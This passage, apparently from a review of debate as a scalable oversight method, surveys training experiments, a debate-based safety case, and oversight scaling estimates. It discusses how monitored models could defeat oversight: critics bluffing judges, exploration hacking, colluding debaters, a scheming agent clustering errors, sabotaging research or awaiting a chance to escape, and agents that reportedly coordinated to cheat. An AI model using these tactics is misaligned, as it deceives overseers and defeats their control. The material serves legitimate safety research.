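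Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks and models. The Qwen3 model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, so they think Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own network still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the network's parameters.

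The word limits probably matter at least as much, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated the game when there were none. Wells and colleagues also blame the rules, under which their critic always gained by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, had no reason to be honest, and had the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the generator exposes a spurious objection, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or whether the critic would keep finding subtler tricks. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for using a jury of different judges, since one judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win.

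Wells and colleagues call their results "signs-of-life" and advise against reading too much into them. The main comparison used one random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than the RLAIF prompts.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to test debate rules without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored the results, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each player always submitted the best of n attempts.

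Suppose N solutions are in order of score, with the worst first. The chance that the solution in position k is the best of n random draws is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the bottom half has a combined chance of 0.1%. Raising n, the number of draws, therefore simulates stronger training and lets researchers strengthen the generator without changing the critic, or vice versa.

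The test covered 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, solutions chosen by the judge's score alone won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the generator more thinking tokens, so the benefit did not come only from extra computation.

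However, strengthening the critic made almost no difference, and an ordinary prompted critic was enough on most questions. This fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, which depends on the two sides improving together. It also conflicts with preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, in which Alice did no better against a critic that wasn't being trained than under RLAIF.

The most likely explanation is that choosing among existing attempts is much weaker than training. A model in training can learn a trick on one problem, use it on the next and get better at it, while Gould and colleagues' method treats each question separately. Alice will probably find weaknesses in a critic that never changes if she has a whole training run to look for them. Gould and colleagues suggest that a stronger critic may start to matter only once the generator has begun to exploit the ordinary one. Their debaters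 also had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which probably made the judge suspicious of the real flaw too.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims. The questions came from the same collection of long stories as in earlier studies. Alice and Bob started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger models judged each final subclaim. Bob trained at every iteration to bring his probabilities closer to those verdicts, and Alice trained at every fifth iteration to earn rewards from his mistakes.

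Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and his probabilities did not steadily improve. Alice's reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou compare these results with the assumptions behind the theory. The theory assumes that Bob's probabilities are accurate on average, but they remained unreliable. It assumes that arguments are stable, but Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. It assumes that each player responds well to the other, but Alice barely responded. Finally, it assumes that the verdicts at the end are dependable, but the stronger models' verdicts were noisy.

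Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale. The evidence for this is weak. Models this small struggle to split a question about a long story into sensible parts, and the debates were too shallow to include the obfuscated arguments the protocol was designed to handle. If Alice's behaviour hardly changed, the experiment also can't show what she would learn from these rewards. It does show that ordinary training can fail to find the strategies the theory predicts. Guan and Hou recommend training Bob on clear subclaims with reliable answers before letting Alice train against him.

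### Stability, performance and cost

One worry in 2018 was that training would go in cycles. A steady win rate can't rule this out, because both players may be changing at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore had each version of Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice kept improving for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. They could have missed a slower cycle, since they compared only versions that were at most 5% of a training run apart.

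Training was stable only with a lower learning rate and a limit on Bob's critiques. Without that limit, the game became very one-sided. Bob also stopped improving early, which may be one reason Alice never became as accurate as a model trained on the true answers.

In this experiment, debate produced a slightly better model than RLAIF, despite concerns that it would produce weaker models than other methods. RLAIF is the relevant comparison for tasks without an answer key. But Kenton and colleagues measured the difference only in mathematics. They expect a judge to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no objectively correct answer.

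Debate training also takes more steps to reach its best accuracy, and each step includes Bob's critiques as well as Alice's solutions. Giving Alice and Bob separate networks would stop them from interfering with each other's learning but would double the memory needed for the model. Wells and colleagues estimated that a small run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, would cost $250. Comparing four sets of rules, with three runs each, would cost about $3,000, and a larger model could raise that tenfold. Gould and colleagues' method avoids training but costs about $500 per question. Guan and Hou needed four days to train their largest model for 120 iterations.

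The 2018 worry that debate training could teach models to deceive remains, because the critic, Bob, learned to bluff and shares a network with Alice. Even if developers discard Bob's critiques, they will release the network that learned to write them. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

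## Whether debate could make a superhuman system safe, 2025–2026

Kenton and colleagues could tell that debate training was working because they had the answers to their mathematics problems. A developer whose model is more capable than its staff will have no answers to check much of the model's work against, and will need some other reason to trust it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a model trained by debate. Irving co-wrote it with three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Many of the sketch's details are hypothetical and depend on research that nobody has done yet.

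### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The sketch is about a model slightly better than people at AI research, working inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection. The model can use the computers there freely for perhaps 12 hours, then returns something like a research paper that replaces one or two weeks of human work. The developers reset the datacentre before the next question. They don't ask about matters of value, where human judgement may be less reliable.

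The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. To argue that it won't, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, where neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the model is in use.
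4. A model that is wrong so rarely cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

"Honest" has a narrow meaning here. Buhl and colleagues count a model as honest if its answers are correct, whatever its reasons for giving them. The claims rest on five main assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
| --- | --- |
| People judge the final subclaims well enough | Training rewards answers that exploit people's mistakes |
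| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Debate reaches conclusions that a full examination of the arguments would reject |
| The models try the strategies that would earn the most reward | Training settles down while better play remains untried |
| Training continues while the model is in use | The model can start to behave differently after training ends |
| A few errors do little damage | A single uncaught error may be a disaster |

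### The procedure that debate has to imitate

The developer can't compare the model's answers with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path through them. M would take too much computation to run. But if M's answers are true and debate gives the same answers, debate's answers are also true.

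Obfuscated arguments would stop debate from matching M. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent them, but that protocol works only for stable arguments. When the model has no stable argument, Buhl and colleagues expect to get no answer, which would make the system less useful but not less safe.

M might also give false answers. It may miss truths that experts know only by intuition. A dishonest debater can define a word differently in different subclaims, so that each looks correct to the person judging it. Cross-examination would expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Finally, training only gets close to an equilibrium, so debate reproduces M with small errors, and M's conclusions must hold despite them. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support this last requirement and left its evidence box blank in their diagram.

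### Strategies the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model does. Suppose Bob could win many more debates by pointing out a certain kind of flaw. If he tries this once in every 1,000 debates, a training run of 100,000 debates gives him about 100 successful examples to learn from, but if he never tries it, he has none.

A model might avoid a strategy so that training won't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. The developer would see rewards level off, as they also do when the debaters have learned to play well.

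Buhl and colleagues therefore want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. They suggest several ways to look for it:

- Stop training Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
- Take the best of many attempts by a trusted model, and use its reward as a minimum for what the model in training should be able to find.
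- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Study the network's internal structure for signs that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect.

They don't know how to get a robust guarantee this way, and they expect to need new techniques for examining models from the inside. They would still rather work on this problem than look directly for a scheming model, because reward is easier to define than scheming. But any guarantee would depend on the quality of the judge who supplies the reward. If the judge has a blind spot, a model that explores thoroughly is more likely to find it.

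Even a cooperative model might not reach the equilibrium. Algorithms can efficiently solve games of this general type when every option fits in a table, but that is little evidence of what a large neural network would do. Buhl and colleagues call their evidence on this point weak.

### What a small error rate allows

After release, the developer keeps holding debates about the model's answers and actions and keeps retraining it on the results. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the delay before retraining, T the number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that debate training leaves. The sketch suggests that the total harm, compared with a perfectly aligned model, would grow no faster than some constant times

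ρk√T + ρε′T.

If T rises from 10,000 to a million, the first term grows 10 times larger and the second 100 times. Retraining limits the loss from adapting to new situations, but the mistakes that debate can't catch continue at the same rate. Both terms are also proportional to ρ, so the bound provides little assurance if one decision can do enormous harm.

The sketch's argument against sabotage holds only if a run contains fewer bad actions than it takes to ruin a paper undetected. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes ten bad ones. If each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more bad actions is about one in ten million. That chance rises to more than half if each action has a 1 in 100 chance of being bad.

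A scheming model's errors would not be independent. If each run had 1,000 actions, the model could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take 100 bad actions in the next, and its average error rate would still be one in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as possible, and they reset the datacentre so that errors can't accumulate between runs. However, they acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. The developer would therefore need some limit on how errors cluster, as well as on their average rate.

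A version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times as an extra check, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 30% chance of passing each of ten independent debates, its chance of passing all ten is about six in a million. However, a sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate passes all ten only about 60% of the time. Repeating the debate does not help if every debate overlooks the same flaw, and a paper can also mislead without containing a false sentence.

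Debate combined with retraining does not work for a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action, because the retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several candidate actions before the model acts, but they don't claim this would be enough. They conclude that their sketch does not support a strong safety argument with current techniques. Its most practical use may be for early systems that do alignment research under tight restrictions, before anyone builds a system too dangerous to use this way.

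### When the gap in ability grows

The sketch assumes a model that is not extremely superhuman. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the model gets further ahead of its overseer. They wanted numerical estimates because other dangerous technologies have them. American regulators, for example, expect a nuclear reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

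In Engels and colleagues' debate game, one model played both debaters, who argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and another judged. The overseer won if the judge chose the right answer. Thirteen models took part, and the game used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

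On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose wrongly. On the fourth, general ability made little difference to either role. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. But a more capable model also argues better for the true answer, which would probably roughly cancel out its greater skill in arguing for the false one. The result depends on the debater with the true answer doing its best to win.

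They also studied what happens when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Recursive reward modelling has a similar structure. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. Making the steps smaller raises p but requires more of them, which creates more chances to fail.

The table shows the results of their formula for a target model 400 points above the first overseer, assuming that a one-point gain in general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. An overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time in the first game and half of the time in the second.

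| Number of steps | Success when the game favours the overseer | Success when the game is even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

Going in steps helps only if the game already favours the overseer, and even then too many steps make things worse.

Using the ratings from their experiments and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate at a gap of 400 points. Their three other games had much lower figures:

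- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a killer.
- 10.0% for finding hidden malicious behaviour in code.
- 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its developer.

Debate looks better mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. As the gap grew, the estimate for debate fell towards 50%, so at a gap of 400 points the judge was barely better than guessing.

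The 51.7% estimate is an extrapolation. The models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, and Engels and colleagues tested single steps of oversight, not whole chains. They assumed that the steps are independent, although a mistake at one step could well cause another at the next. The models also lied because they were prompted to. These limits make 51.7% a poor estimate of the chance that debate will control a superhuman system, but the study gives no reason to expect that a fixed judge can keep up with increasingly capable systems indefinitely.

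### Debaters who cooperate

Engels and colleagues mention that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so if they share a goal that matters more to them than winning, one debater could leave the other's lies unchallenged.

The standard reply to concerns about collusion is that the game is zero-sum. Bob gains whenever he exposes a lie, so training should reward any copy of Bob that breaks the agreement. A single betrayal won't undo collusion, but if Bob occasionally betrays Alice, reinforcement learning will make betrayal more common. The reply fails if Bob never betrays her, in which case collusion is a form of exploration hacking. An exploration guarantee would address both collusion and exploration hacking, because Bob gives up available reward when he keeps quiet.

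Buhl and colleagues also worry that the simulated judge might collude with the model in training by misrepresenting human judgement. They would try to show that the judge isn't capable of this, but they aren't sure the argument would hold for a judge good enough to do the job. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe groups of AI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks in the summer of 2026. Those agents weren't rewarded for exposing one another, as debaters are, so the episode shows that models can collude but doesn't test whether debate would stop them.

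### Persuasion and deception

Debate training rewards a model for persuading its judge, so the model might learn to deceive the judge and later use that skill on people outside the debate.

Defenders of debate can answer that the judge hears from two equally persuasive models, while someone talking to a single model hears only one side. The flat debater ratings in Engels and colleagues' study fit this answer. The training experiments fit it less well, because critics in them learned to bluff and mislead the judge. An opponent gives some protection against persuasion, but the amount depends on the rules of the debate, and nobody has tested it with debaters as far ahead of people as the safety case would require.

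The sketch limits the danger by restricting what the model can do. The agent in the datacentre can't talk to anyone. A second copy talks to researchers to help them plan their work, but it can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. Buhl and colleagues would write a separate safety case for this copy, covering risks such as blackmail or persuading researchers to give it more access. They also expect emotional appeals to matter less in technical questions than in moral ones.

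Their definition of honesty doesn't fully answer the objection. If Alice's answers are correct, the claim about her error rate holds even if the same network has learned to deceive when it plays Bob. A low error rate in debates can't show whether the network would also deceive in other work.

### Mistakes that people share

Debate can tolerate some mistakes by human judges. If judges err at random in 10% of debates on some type of question, the honest answer still earns more reward on average, so training favours it. If some feature of the question leads them to the wrong verdict 60% of the time, the false answer earns more, and further training reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues therefore worry about systematic errors and expect random ones to average out.

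Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for diverse juries from Voudouris and colleagues (2026). A false argument that works only on judges who trust technical language will always win before a jury of five copies of such a judge, but it loses if three of the five jurors don't share the weakness. The jurors have to differ in which false arguments persuade them, however, and many errors are common to nearly everyone. When Carro and colleagues tested juries, a weighted vote was the most accurate procedure for human judges, but no kind of jury significantly improved the accuracy of model judges.

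Buhl and colleagues propose letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This could keep bad verdicts out of training, but a debater might also block questions to avoid debates it would lose. The developer could measure judges' errors in trial debates about mathematics, where the answers are known, but people may be worse at judging research plans. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the error rate would have to be, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

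### Correct answers and bad motives

A model can give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, an agent whose real aim was to copy itself onto as many computers as possible would do well in debates while that kept it in use, then act on its aim when it had the chance. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) consider it very likely that AI systems much smarter than people will pursue the wrong goals, and they expect this to be lethal.

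Researchers often divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means rewarding the behaviour people want, and inner alignment, which means that the model adopts the intended goal and keeps to it in new situations. In its forum version of the sketch, UK AISI argues that debate solves outer alignment if the assumptions about exploration, obfuscated arguments and human input hold, and that continued training then deals with inner alignment well enough for low-stakes settings.

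This reply doesn't require the model to have good motives. If every action may lead to a debate and more training, the agent that wants to copy itself can never safely stop behaving well. It could still wait for one action that would let it escape, which is why the sketch also needs a secure datacentre.

For more dangerous systems, Buhl and colleagues mainly offer the hope that a model means well, or is at least not egregiously misaligned. They would put significant weight on this if a developer could prove that the model's error rate was very low. The inference seems weak, because a patient schemer would give the same correct answers in training as a model with good intentions. Methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave differently might help to tell the two apart, and the sketch already needs something similar for its exploration guarantee.

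### Yudkowsky, Irving and Christiano on the prospects

In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *The Problem*, discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving was by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), published that November, they began by taking turns stating beliefs, and each raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed with the other. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, which means aligning systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

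Their published work has more in common than this suggests. Neither *The Problem* nor the safety case that Irving co-wrote supports training a superintelligence by debate in its current form. *The Problem* predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. Irving and his co-authors write in the safety case that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on arguments like it.

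The strongest argument for Yudkowsky's side is that wrong goals have worse consequences as systems become more capable, while the sketch's protections work only for systems that are easy to confine. The strongest argument for Irving's side is that the first systems to need such protection may be only slightly superhuman, and a developer who could trust them with alignment research would have help with the harder problem. Much therefore depends on how long models stay in the range where the sketch applies, which can't be determined from the sketch.

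Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, now thinks that period might be short. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

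Combining several approaches could give better odds than relying on one, and Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate alongside tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. If any one of three approaches would be enough, each had a 40% chance of working, and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. However, the failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that hides its abilities in training may also hide them in tests.

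Patel reports that the remaining hope is for AI systems to find a solution themselves while progress is accelerating. These systems would do the kind of research that the sketch assigns to its agent, and people would have to judge whether the solution was sound before relying on it.
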